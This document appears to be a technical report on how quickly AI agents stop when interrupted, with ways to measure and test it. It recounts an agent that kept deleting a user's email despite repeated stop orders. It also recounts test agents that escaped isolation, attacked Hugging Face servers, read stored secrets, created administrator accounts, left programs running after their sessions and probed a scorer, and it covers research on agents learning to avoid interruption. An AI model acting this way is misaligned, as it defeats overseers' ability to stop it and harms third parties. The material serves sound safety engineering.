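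Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept issuing commands. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes a later message in which she told the agent it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

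The account is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists it as her report. About two minutes passed between her first order and her last, so the cessation latency was probably longer than that. Nobody has published when the agent stopped.

Yue explained that the agent had ignored her original instruction because the instruction was lost during *compaction*, in which the harness condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limits. Her large inbox had triggered the compaction. This doesn't explain why the stop messages failed. The harness may have held them until the task ended, or the model may have received them and continued. A stop command that the harness carried out itself would have avoided both problems.

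### Undoing completed steps

The agent in Yue's screenshot planned to move old messages to the trash. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so the owner can restore them. Restoring them is a simple *compensating transaction*, an action that reverses the effect of one already completed.

When an agent stops partway through a sequence, it may need several compensating transactions. Suppose a purchasing agent replaces a company's 40 laptops in five steps:

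| Step | Compensating transaction | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve €40,000 in the budget | Release the money | 1 s |
| 2. Have the supplier set aside 40 laptops | Release the laptops | 4 s |
| 3. Pay the supplier €40,000 | Obtain a refund | 20 s |
| 4. Book the delivery | Cancel the booking | 5 s |
| 5. Erase the old laptops | None | – |

The supplier gives a full refund within an hour of payment and keeps 10 percent after that. A manager interrupts the agent just after step 3.

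With a hard stop, she kills the process. The company has now paid for 40 laptops, but nobody has arranged delivery and no program is left to handle the order. A colleague notices the payment 16 hours later and asks for a refund, but the supplier keeps €4,000.

With a controlled stop, the harness starts no further steps and runs a clean-up program that undoes the completed ones in reverse order. The program gets the supplier to agree to a refund, releases the laptops and then releases the budget. This takes 25 seconds. The money may not arrive for several days, but the company loses nothing. The refund comes first because if the program released the laptops and the refund then failed, the company would have paid for goods it could no longer claim.

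Cessation latency is zero in both cases, but safe-state latency is 25 seconds with the controlled stop and more than 16 hours with the hard stop.

The manager can combine the two methods by killing the agent immediately and having a separate program do the clean-up. This is safer when the agent is at fault. The harness must record each step before starting it. If the interrupt arrives during step 3, the record shows that the agent attempted a payment, and the clean-up program can check with the bank whether it went through. If the harness recorded each step only afterward, the payment might be missing from the record.

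The clean-up program also needs its own credentials, because if it shared the agent's, revoking them would block the refund. A compensating transaction can also fail, so the program should keep trying until a deadline and then call a person.

No program can restore the data on the old laptops, so the designer puts that step last. When an irreversible action can't come last, a delay can help. Gmail can hold outgoing mail for up to 30 seconds so that the sender can cancel it. If a harness held mail for 30 seconds and took 10 seconds to respond to a stop, it could still cancel every message the agent sent in the 20 seconds before the interrupt.

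### Trees of delegated agents

An agent that delegates work to others, which may delegate it again, forms a tree with itself at the root. If each agent passes the stop command to the agents below it, the time for a given agent to stop is

stopping time = sum of the forwarding delays above it + its own delay

As with any group of agents, the stopping time of the whole tree is the largest of these sums.

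Suppose every agent checks for commands between steps that last up to 5 seconds. A stop command to an agent four levels down passes through the root and three other agents, each of which may take 5 seconds to pass it on. The last agent may need another 5 seconds to stop, for a total of 25. If the agent two levels down is in the middle of a 60-second tool call, it may take the full 60 seconds to pass the command on. The agents at the bottom of its branch may then take up to 80 seconds to stop, even if every other branch stopped much earlier.

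A harness that keeps a list of all the agents can send the command to each of them directly. Depth then adds no delay, and the agents below the slow one stop within 5 seconds instead of 80. But the list has to be complete. If 30 agents each start a new one every minute, about a dozen more will appear during a 25-second stop. The harness should block new delegation before it reads the list and sends the commands.

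An agent missing from the list has no guaranteed stopping time. It keeps working until someone finds it, its task ends or it loses something it depends on, such as a credential.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an agent can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they got around the controls.

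OpenAI asked two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

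The timeline below comes mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes a system that the agents had compromised offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet. |
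| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first confirmed command on a Hugging Face server. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
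| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face and blocks new runs. |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the main model's family. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model, which it had missed. |

The detection delay at OpenAI was about 11 and a half days, counting from 8 July. But agents had also reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around that time. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages between agents in early July. The detection delay therefore depends on whose knowledge counts. For the purpose of stopping agents, it makes most sense to count the delay as ending when the information reaches someone who can order a stop.

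The time from the alert on 19 July to the first attempt to stop the runs is known more precisely, at 5 hours and 34 minutes. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account on OpenAI's systems. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should be notified within 30 minutes of concerning activity and are expected to pause it if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A pause by 13:03, if it took effect quickly, would have come 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

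The cessation latency is unknown because OpenAI does not say when the last run stopped. The safe-state latency was at least 7 hours and 18 minutes, measured from when staff began stopping the runs until they deleted the administrator account at 00:55 on 20 July. Until then, the account remained a way into the system. Early that day, staff also ended six programs that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 file repositories that the agents had used for messages.

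The agents had access to Hugging Face's systems for 33 to 56 hours after their first command. The range is wide because the reports give only the date of the cut-off. The attack began on a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives no detection time, but it says that serious alerts now page someone within minutes on any day of the week. Cutting off access protected Hugging Face but did not stop the agents, and OpenAI's own systems were still exposed to them.

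OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible four days after the disclosure. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI discovered the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Staff had begun stopping the runs the day before this discovery, so they did not need to identify the victim first.

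Some of the agents' work continued without them. Wijk and colleagues describe small programs that waited for an agent's run to end and then sent information about the scorer to the message board. The agents also left a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the runs at OpenAI would not have removed it. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access.

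The agents also delegated work in a way that a list of parent and child agents would not have shown. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments on the message board, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received work that originated with that agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent.

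Around the start of 12 July, a large fraction of the agents ended at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack that the researchers had identified. The researchers don't know why. The attack then slowed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions by the agents on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The agents may also have done less because they were learning little about the scorer, so the fall doesn't show how much the coordinators mattered. But the attack continued without them, so removing them was not enough to end it.

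Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response, so the response times come from the company's own account. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its main findings.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company said it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, staff traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue.

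## How the agent's own behaviour changes the stopping time

Nothing the model writes can delay a stop that the harness carries out itself. If the harness instead passes the stop to the model as a message, the latency includes the time the model takes to read it and change course.

The invoice agent obeyed its stop message but finished the current invoice first. If it had stopped as soon as it read the message, its cessation latency would have been 2.8 seconds instead of 8, and the company would have kept €500.

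The agent's behaviour can also delay a stop that the harness enforces. An agent can often do the same job with one script that runs for a minute or with ten commands that take six seconds each. If the harness can't interrupt a running command, the longest wait is sixty seconds with the script and six seconds with the separate commands.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested what happens when someone interrupts it. They first let a model finish a problem and recorded the length of its reasoning. They then cut the reasoning off at a point between 10 and 90 percent of that length, inserted an interrupt and let the model continue. They used three kinds of interrupt:

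- A *hard interrupt* closes the reasoning, so the model has to answer immediately. A stricter version also starts the answer in the required format, such as a block of code.
- A *soft interrupt* asks the model to answer faster but lets it go on reasoning.
- An *update* changes the problem, so that the model can only answer correctly if it takes the change into account.

The problems came from three sets of mathematics questions and one set of programming tasks, LiveCodeBench. Of the mathematics sets, GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH-500 is harder, and AIME is an American competition for strong school students. The main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, which anyone can download. Wu and colleagues could not run the same test on commercial models because their providers don't let outsiders interrupt the reasoning.

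Each kind of interrupt had its own typical failure:

| Interrupt | Failure | What the model does | Largest reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Reasoning leakage | Continues its reasoning inside the answer | Answers up to ten times longer |
| Soft | Panic | Drops its reasoning almost immediately and answers wrongly | Accuracy down by up to 30 percent |
| Update | Self-doubt | Questions the update and keeps working on the old problem | Accuracy down by up to 60 percent, from all causes |

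Accuracy was generally higher when the hard interrupt came later. Leakage was worst after early interrupts on harder problems. The stricter version of the interrupt shortened answers in mathematics but made them less accurate. It had little effect in programming, because the models often continued their reasoning in code comments. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes gave its answer and then explained it.

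Leakage delays the model's answers, so it can slow a controlled stop that depends on one. Suppose the harness needs a list of placed orders from an interrupted purchasing agent, so that a clean-up program can cancel them. If the answer normally takes 10 seconds, leakage could stretch it to 100. A harness that keeps its own record of the orders avoids this delay. Leakage can't delay a stop that the harness enforces, because the harness can end the model's output after any token.

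On the easy problems, soft interrupts, which ask a model to hurry, made Qwen3 and GPT-OSS write less with little loss of accuracy, but hardly changed how much Magistral wrote. When the request came 90 percent of the way through, the models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it, because they used tokens responding to the request itself. Asking an agent to hurry when it has nearly finished may therefore slow it down.

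Wu and colleagues counted a model as panicking if it closed its reasoning after using less than 1 percent of the space it had left. Models panicked on the harder problems. A test of latency alone would give panic an excellent score, but panic could be dangerous in a controlled stop. For example, an agent under time pressure might report, without checking, that no orders were pending.

Getting a model to reason more briefly did not solve either problem when Wu and colleagues tested Chain of Draft, a method that asks for very short reasoning steps. With a hard interrupt at 30 percent, Qwen3-8B's answers were still 6.27 times as long as without an interrupt on the programming tasks, and 1.38 times as long on AIME. After a soft interrupt at the same point on AIME, the model panicked in 13.1 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent when it reasoned normally.

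### Updates that the model doubts

Wu and colleagues altered a published problem, let the model start on it, and then sent an update that corrected it back to the original. GPT-5 wrote the alterations and the researchers checked them by hand. Because a model might have passed by reproducing a memorised answer, they also gave the models the altered problems without the updates. The models almost never produced the original answer, which suggests that they were solving the problem they were given.

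Late updates were the most harmful. In one example, a programming problem allowed scores from 0 to y, and an update raised the minimum to 1. The model noted the correction, reread the original problem, and went back and forth between the two, even though its initial instructions had told it to expect updates and use them. With updates at 30 percent, self-doubt accounted for about 80 percent of the errors, but GPT-OSS showed little of it.

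After the update, Wu and colleagues inserted a sentence in the model's own voice, saying that it had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on AIME, but Qwen3 remained unreliable on the programming tasks. The harness should add such a sentence only after verifying the sender, because otherwise the sentence would help a forged instruction as much as a real one.

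With the added sentence, updating a model was usually faster than restarting it. On the programming tasks, GPT-OSS never used more than 110 percent of the reasoning it had needed without an update. If the update came at 90 percent, it therefore had at most another 20 percent to write, while restarting would have taken about 100 percent.

### What a token count leaves out

Wu and colleagues measured time in tokens because other researchers can reproduce a token count on any machine, while seconds depend on the hardware and the network. To estimate a latency in seconds, an engineer has to add what the count omits:

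latency ≈ delivery + time to first token + tokens / speed + tool time

Suppose an interrupt takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, the model needs 1 second to process it, and leakage turns an answer of 300 tokens into one of 3,000. At 100 tokens a second, the answer is complete after about 31 seconds. On a busy server that produces 20 tokens a second, the same answer takes about 151 seconds.

In these experiments the interrupt took effect exactly at the cut point, so the delivery time was zero, and the models had no tools. An agent needs only about 20 tokens to request a payment or start a script that runs for an hour, so a model that writes little after an interrupt may still do a lot of harm. Wu and colleagues expect similar failures in agents that use tools but have not tested this.

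The cut points are also relative, so the same percentage can mean very different amounts of time. GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on average to solve a LiveCodeBench problem on the researchers' hardware, and ten percent of that is more than 36 seconds. For a short school problem, ten percent may be less than a second.

### Changing a web agent's task halfway

Zou and colleagues sent web agents new information partway through a task and measured their responses in actions instead of tokens. None of the messages told the agent to stop, so the results are about switching rather than stopping.

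The table shows the results when the message added a requirement. Success means the agent met the updated goal within 30 actions of the message. The last two columns compare each run with one in which the agent never received the message.

| Model | Success | Change in actions per task | Change in tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | −1.0 | +8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | +0.8 | +22% |
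| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 0.0 | +44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | +0.2 | +20% |
| Qwen3 | 26% | +0.4 | +13% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | −0.5 | +3% |

Haiku took the same number of actions with the message as without it but wrote 44 percent more. Each action took longer to arrive because the model wrote more before it, a delay that does not show up in a count of actions. Most of the extra writing came in tasks that Haiku failed with or without the message, where it added about 2,600 tokens on average.

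The agents that adapted usually did so within the first ten actions, after which the success rate levelled off. Waiting for another twenty actions seldom helped, so an operator who sees no sign of the new goal after ten has good reason to stop the agent and restart it.

A message can also make the agent fail a task. In one to five of the 165 tasks, depending on the model, the agent succeeded without the message but failed with it. Sonnet took about 22 more actions in its four such cases. These cases are too few to compare the models, but they show that an interrupt can lengthen a run as well as redirect it.

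Zou and colleagues describe a failed run in which an agent was comparing the walking and driving times to a university. The agent had already entered a starting point on a map site when the user told it to start from Randyland instead. It acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong route. If a test had timed the switch by the acknowledgement, it would have recorded a fast one even though the agent never changed the route.

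Zou and colleagues also sent up to three messages in one task. Success usually rose with each message, because each contained information the agent needed. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 21.2 to 20.6 percent between the second message and the third. That difference is a single task out of 165, so it could easily be chance, though Zou and colleagues take it as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones.

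### How quickly voice models stop talking

Tests of voice models measure response time to interrupts in seconds. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) timed how long five systems took to fall silent after a user began to interrupt them. The test used 200 interruptions, along with speech the systems should have ignored.

| System | Stop latency after an interruption | Answered the interruption | Answered speech meant for someone else | Answered background speech |
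|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 0.23 s | 78% | 91% | 93% |
| Moshi | 1.16 s | 50% | 20% | 21% |
| Freeze-Omni | 1.42 s | 72% | 58% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 2.20 s | 33% | 0% | 70% |
| Nova Sonic | 2.25 s | 24% | 10% | 1% |

GPT-4o stopped about ten times as fast as Nova Sonic, but it also stopped for almost everything besides real interruptions. When the user spoke to another person, GPT-4o fell silent after 0.18 seconds and usually answered. Nova Sonic ignored nearly all the background speech, but after a real interruption it carried on with its previous answer in 71 percent of trials. Lin and colleagues see a trade-off between how quickly an agent stops and how well it recognises which speech it should stop for.

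These systems are no longer current. *DuplexAct* tested ten models in 2026, including newer ones from OpenAI and Google. GPT-Realtime-2.1 took 1.61 seconds to stop and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took 1.74, and both stopped in every trial. The slowest model, Raon-SpeechChat, took 5.20 seconds but still passed in 95 percent of trials because the benchmark sets no deadline, so even a model that talks over the user until it has finished its answer counts as having stopped. Six of the ten models took longer on average than the two seconds that *MTR-DuplexBench* allows.

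In *DuplexAct*, Moshi stopped fastest, with a latency of 0.96 seconds, but it was also the model most likely to start talking again while the user was still speaking. It did so in about 29 percent of the trials where it stopped in time to be tested for this. Each of the other nine models stayed silent in at least 93 percent of such trials.

Moshi and Freeze-Omni appear in both benchmarks. Moshi was 0.2 seconds faster in *DuplexAct* than in Lin and colleagues' test, and Freeze-Omni was almost 0.4 seconds slower. A difference of a few tenths of a second between models measured in separate tests is therefore little evidence that one is faster.

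A voice model's latency depends partly on how often it takes in new sound. *D2* (2026) varied the length of the chunks in which one model processes speech. Lengthening them from 80 to 1,040 milliseconds raised the interruption latency from 0.40 to 1.30 seconds, an increase nearly equal to the added chunk length. But the longer chunks also made the model better at waiting through a pause in the user's sentence, which it did in 62 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent with the shortest chunks.

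The rule for acting on a model's output can matter as much as the model. *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes a component of the same name that decides when a voice system should respond. The paper kept the component's predictions the same and changed only how the system acted on them. Decisions took 3.38 seconds on average when the system waited for a prediction that a response was due, and 1.32 seconds when it also acted on a prediction that the user was interrupting. The success rate rose from 89 to 98 percent with this change. Both averages cover only successful cases, so they exclude failures to respond.

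### How training can teach an agent to avoid interrupts

Training can change the agent's behaviour. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to choose the actions that have earned the most reward. If an interrupt reduces the agent's reward, training can teach it to avoid interrupts.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching a box earns 1 and sorting earns 0.6, because the owner cares more about the boxes outside. But it rains half the time, and then someone shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it learns to stay inside, although the owner only meant to protect it from the rain.

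Their solution treats an interrupt as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour. It has three parts:

- a *trigger*, I, which is 1 when the agent should be interrupted and 0 when it should not, though it can also take values in between. A signed message from an operator could set it to 1, and so could a sensor that detects a cliff edge.
- a *probability of obeying*, θ
- an *interruption policy*, which is what the agent does when it obeys, such as stopping all movement or stepping back from the edge

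At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I and its ordinary policy otherwise.

It may seem odd to let an agent ignore a stop command on purpose. The reason is that an agent interrupted every time it entered a certain situation would never learn what its other actions there lead to. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ start below 1 and rise toward it as the agent gains experience. One schedule they allow is

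θ = 1 − c / √n

where n is the number of times the agent has been in the situation and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent obeys 90 percent of the time after 100 visits and 99 percent after 10,000.

The agent obeys an interrupt only with probability θ, which adds to the latency. If the operator keeps the button pressed, the agent draws again at each step and takes (1 − θ) / θ steps on average before obeying. This is only 0.11 steps when θ is 90 percent, but an agent that has been in a situation four times obeys half the time and takes one extra step on average. The most dangerous period is therefore early in training, when the agent is also least competent. Once it has finished learning, the designer can set θ to 1.

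Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training don't prevent it from learning to choose the actions that would be best with no further interruptions. The warehouse robot, for example, would keep fetching boxes. Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns.

### Two plans and two ways of learning

Suppose an agent can do a job in two ways. Plan A takes ten six-second steps and earns a reward of 10 if it finishes, but nothing if someone interrupts it. Plan B is a single 60-second step that nobody can interrupt, and it earns 9. Someone presses Stop during 20 percent of jobs.

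Two standard methods, *Q-learning* and *Sarsa*, both keep an estimate of how much reward each action leads to. After every step they move the estimate toward a target:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It is close enough to 1 to ignore in this example.

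When someone interrupts Plan A, the agent's next action is to stop, which earns nothing. Sarsa counts these zero rewards in its estimate, so Plan A is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Plan B is worth 9, so the agent learns to choose Plan B. Q-learning instead uses the value of the best next action, which is to continue, even when an interrupt prevented the agent from taking it. It therefore values Plan A at 10, and the agent learns to choose Plan A.

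| | Plan A | Plan B | Choice | Longest wait for a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning includes interruptions (Sarsa) | 8 | 9 | B | 60 s |
| Learning ignores interruptions (Q-learning) | 10 | 9 | A | 6 s |

The Sarsa agent has learned to work in one long step, which takes ten times as long to stop, because it received more reward that way. It does not aim to resist interrupts and may have no information that the Stop button exists. With these rewards, the agent comes to prefer Plan B as soon as more than 10 percent of jobs are interrupted.

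Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses the action its ordinary policy would have chosen, rather than the one the interrupt imposed. The proof for Q-learning assumes that there are finitely many situations and that the agent can always return to each one and keeps doing so forever, so it doesn't cover a robot that can fall down the stairs and break.

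"Safely Interruptible Agents" shows that even an ideal agent, one that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. No one could build such an agent, but the result is meant to answer the worry that a sufficiently capable agent would inevitably resist shutdown to protect its reward.

Language models have also resisted being shut down in some experiments, but Plan B shows that training can make an agent slow to stop without any such resistance. Developers who train language-model agents by reinforcement learning could cause this by accident if they scored every interrupted run as a failure. Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent extra reward to make up for what it loses when interrupted. If Plan A still received a reward of 10 after an interruption, even Sarsa would choose it.

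### Agents that learn from each other's interruptions

Another problem arises when several agents learn together, because one agent can learn from interruptions to another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead.

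Suppose Adam is riding in a self-driving car, with Bob's self-driving car behind him. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, because this keeps Adam from slowing it down. If it then snows and Adam needs to brake, he can't do so safely.

Adam's brakes are as fast as before, so a test of his car would show no change in its cessation latency. But the decision delay has grown because Adam now hesitates to issue the interrupt. Fitting each car with a safely interruptible learning method designed for a single agent would not prevent this.

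El Mhamdi and colleagues propose two conditions for *dynamic safe interruptibility* in groups of agents. The agents must keep trying every action in every situation despite interruptions, and what an agent learns from a given situation and action must not depend on how likely interruptions are.

A group of agents using Q-learning can meet the second condition if each agent sees what all the others did and learns the value of their combined actions, but not if each sees only its own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward when their choices match. Interruptions force the first to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. The first agent finds that 0 seldom earns a reward, but it can't tell that this is only because its partner is being interrupted.

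The remedy is to tell every agent after each step whether any agent in the group was interrupted, and to leave the interrupted steps out of the learning. This works in the paper's model because interruptions depend on the situation before the agents act, not on the outcome. When interruptions do depend on the outcome, the remedy can mislead agents. For example, if a supervisor interrupted a delivery robot only after it had slipped on ice, leaving out those steps would teach the robot that ice is safe.

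Leaving out interrupted steps also discards much of what a large group could learn from. If each of 100 agents is independently interrupted in 1 percent of steps, at least one agent is interrupted in 63 percent of steps, and the whole group would learn nothing from those. The proofs apply only to agents that store their estimates in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave agents based on neural networks, including all those built on language models, to later work.

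### Delay within a step

Both of these theories divide time into steps without defining how long a step lasts. An interrupt that the agent obeys takes effect at the next step. An agent can be safely interruptible whether its steps take six milliseconds or an hour, so safe interruptibility does not limit its latency in seconds.

Safe interruptibility also doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer short steps. If Plan B earned 11 instead of 9, a Q-learning agent would choose it and still be safely interruptible, although a stop could take 60 seconds. Ignoring interruptions during learning removes one incentive to work in long steps, but there can be others, for instance if one long script finishes a job faster than ten short commands.

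A designer who wants short steps has to specify this, for example by penalising the agent for long ones. If each second beyond the first ten reduced the reward by 0.05, a Plan B with a reward of 11 would lose 2.5 and end up with 8.5, so the agent would go back to Plan A. But the agent could also avoid the penalty by starting the long script in the background and ending the step immediately. Its steps would then look short, but a harness that stops only the agent would leave the script running. The harness could prevent this by enforcing a time limit on every process the agent starts.

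## How to test stopping time

A time limit on every process helps only if the harness really enforces it. To find out, a tester has to run the agent, interrupt it and time what follows, usually several hundred times. For the invoice agent, the tester would set up a simulated bank that accepts payments without moving any money, and then take these steps:

1. Turn the safe state into a list of checks.
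2. Choose one clock, and a recorder that the agent cannot alter.
3. Interrupt the agent at random moments.
4. In separate trials, interrupt it at the moments most likely to go wrong.
5. Keep watching after each interrupt, record the results and see whether the work can resume.

To test whether the invoice agent is in its safe state, the tester checks that no payment is pending and that none can start. The first check covers the bank's list of payments, the job queue and the schedule. For the second, the tester sends a small payment with the agent's credential and sees whether the bank rejects it.

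### The clock and the recorder

It is better to use one machine both to send the interrupt and to receive the payments. If the harness records when the interrupt went out and the bank records when the last payment arrived, any difference between their clocks becomes an error in the result. A two-second difference would be four times as large as a latency of half a second. Using one machine slightly overstates the latency, because each payment arrives just after the agent sends it, but overstating the latency is safer than understating it.

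In the invoice test, the simulated bank keeps the record, and the agent has no access to it, because the agent's own log is not adequate. An opinion article, Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026), compares agents with Nick Leeson, the trader whose concealed losses of about £827 million brought down the British bank Barings in 1995. Leeson ran the bank's trading in Singapore and also controlled the office that recorded his trades.

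The recorder also needs testing. *Measurement of the Response Time of an Electrosensitive Protective Device* describes a test stand for devices that detect people near machines. A probe enters the detection zone slowly to locate its edge, then quickly to measure the response time. Its developers validated the stand by theoretical analysis, calibration and a series of measurements. For software, the tester can replace the agent with a short script that keeps sending payments until exactly two seconds after the interrupt. If the recorder reports 2.6 seconds, the tester has to find the source of the extra 0.6 seconds before timing any real agent. A script that never stops can test whether the recorder detects a failure to stop.

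### Interrupting at random

The tester should pick the interrupt time at random, with every second of the agent's running time equally likely. Picking a random step and then a random moment within it can greatly underestimate the average wait. For the earlier agent with a few 60-second steps, only 5 percent of such interrupts would fall in a long step, and the tester would measure an average wait of 2.45 seconds instead of 18.8.

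The tester doesn't know in advance how long a run will take. Suppose runs last between 2 and 10 minutes. Before each run, a program picks a random time between 0 and 10 minutes and sends the interrupt at that time if the agent is still working. If the agent has already finished, the tester discards the run. A two-minute run is interrupted one time in five and a ten-minute run every time, so each minute of work has the same chance of being interrupted. If the program instead picked a random percentage of each run's length, a minute in a two-minute run would be five times as likely to be interrupted as a minute in a ten-minute run.

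### Interrupting at the worst moments

Random interrupts seldom hit brief but dangerous moments. Suppose an agent makes one transfer in a five-minute run, and 50 milliseconds pass between debiting one account and crediting another. 299 random interrupts have about a 5 percent chance of hitting that gap at least once, so the tester has to trigger an interrupt during the gap deliberately.

| Moment | How to arrange it | What could go wrong |
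|---|---|---|
| Mid-transaction | Make the simulated bank pause for 10 seconds between debit and credit, and interrupt during the pause | Money leaves one account and never reaches the other |
| Longest tool call | Interrupt one second after the call starts | The stop waits for the whole call |
| Most sub-agents | Interrupt while the agent is delegating work | A new sub-agent starts too late to receive the command |
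| Heavy load | Run as many agents as the company ever would, and stop them all together | The commands wait in a queue |
| Late in a long session | Let the conversation grow for an hour before the interrupt | The model takes longer to read the stop message |

These trials are not a random sample, so the tester must keep them out of any calculation about typical stops. The tester uses them to find the slowest stop and compare it with the time budget.

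### What to record after each interrupt

For each trial, the tester records the cessation latency, the safe-state latency, the overrun, the damage and whether the work can resume. For example, the last payment might go out 2.9 seconds after the interrupt and clear after 64 seconds. The overrun would be one payment of €500, and the damage would be an invoice that the company's books still list as unpaid because the agent stopped before updating them.

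To test resumption, the tester restarts the agent where it left off, lets it finish and checks whether it has paid every invoice exactly once. In this trial the agent would pay the mislabelled invoice again, which a tester who looked only at the 2.9 seconds would miss.

The tester also has to watch for long enough. If the agent's credentials remain valid for an hour, a two-minute watch would miss a sub-agent that used them after 40 minutes. If the agent has scheduled a task for next month, the tester can move the simulated system's clock forward and see whether the task runs.

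### How many trials

The average is a poor measure of the slowest stops, which usually cause the harm. A *percentile* is more useful. The 99th percentile is the time that 99 percent of stops do not exceed.

A tester can put an upper limit on it without knowing anything about how the latencies vary. Each random trial has a 99 percent chance of falling at or below the 99th percentile. The chance that n independent trials all do so is

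0.99ⁿ

With 299 trials, the chance that none exceeds the 99th percentile of stopping time is 4.95 percent. In the other 95 percent of cases, the slowest trial exceeds it. So a tester who runs 299 trials can say, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 99 percent of stops take no longer than the slowest one in the test.

A single freak result can make this limit uselessly high. A tester who decides in advance to use the second-largest result instead can tolerate one, but needs more trials:

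| Percentile | Trials needed, using the largest result | Trials needed, using the second largest |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 29 | 46 |
| 95th | 59 | 93 |
| 99th | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9th | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If each trial takes ten minutes, 299 trials take about 50 hours and 2,995 take three weeks. Running many at once saves time, but trials that share a server may slow one another down, and then they are no longer independent. The limit applies only to the conditions of the test. If the company's real invoices are longer than the test invoices, real stops may take longer.

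### Trials that never end

Statisticians call a latency *censored* when the tester knows only that it exceeds the time observed, as happens after a refusal. The refusal still counts as a trial, and it ranks above every measured latency. A single refusal among 299 trials therefore leaves the largest result without a value, so the tester can't use it to put a limit on the 99th percentile. Planning 473 trials and using the second-largest result would still give a limit after one refusal.

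The refusal rate belongs in the report as a separate figure, with its uncertainty. If the agent never stops in 3 of 300 trials, the observed rate is 1 percent, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the agent stops in all of 299 trials, the true rate is probably below 1 percent.

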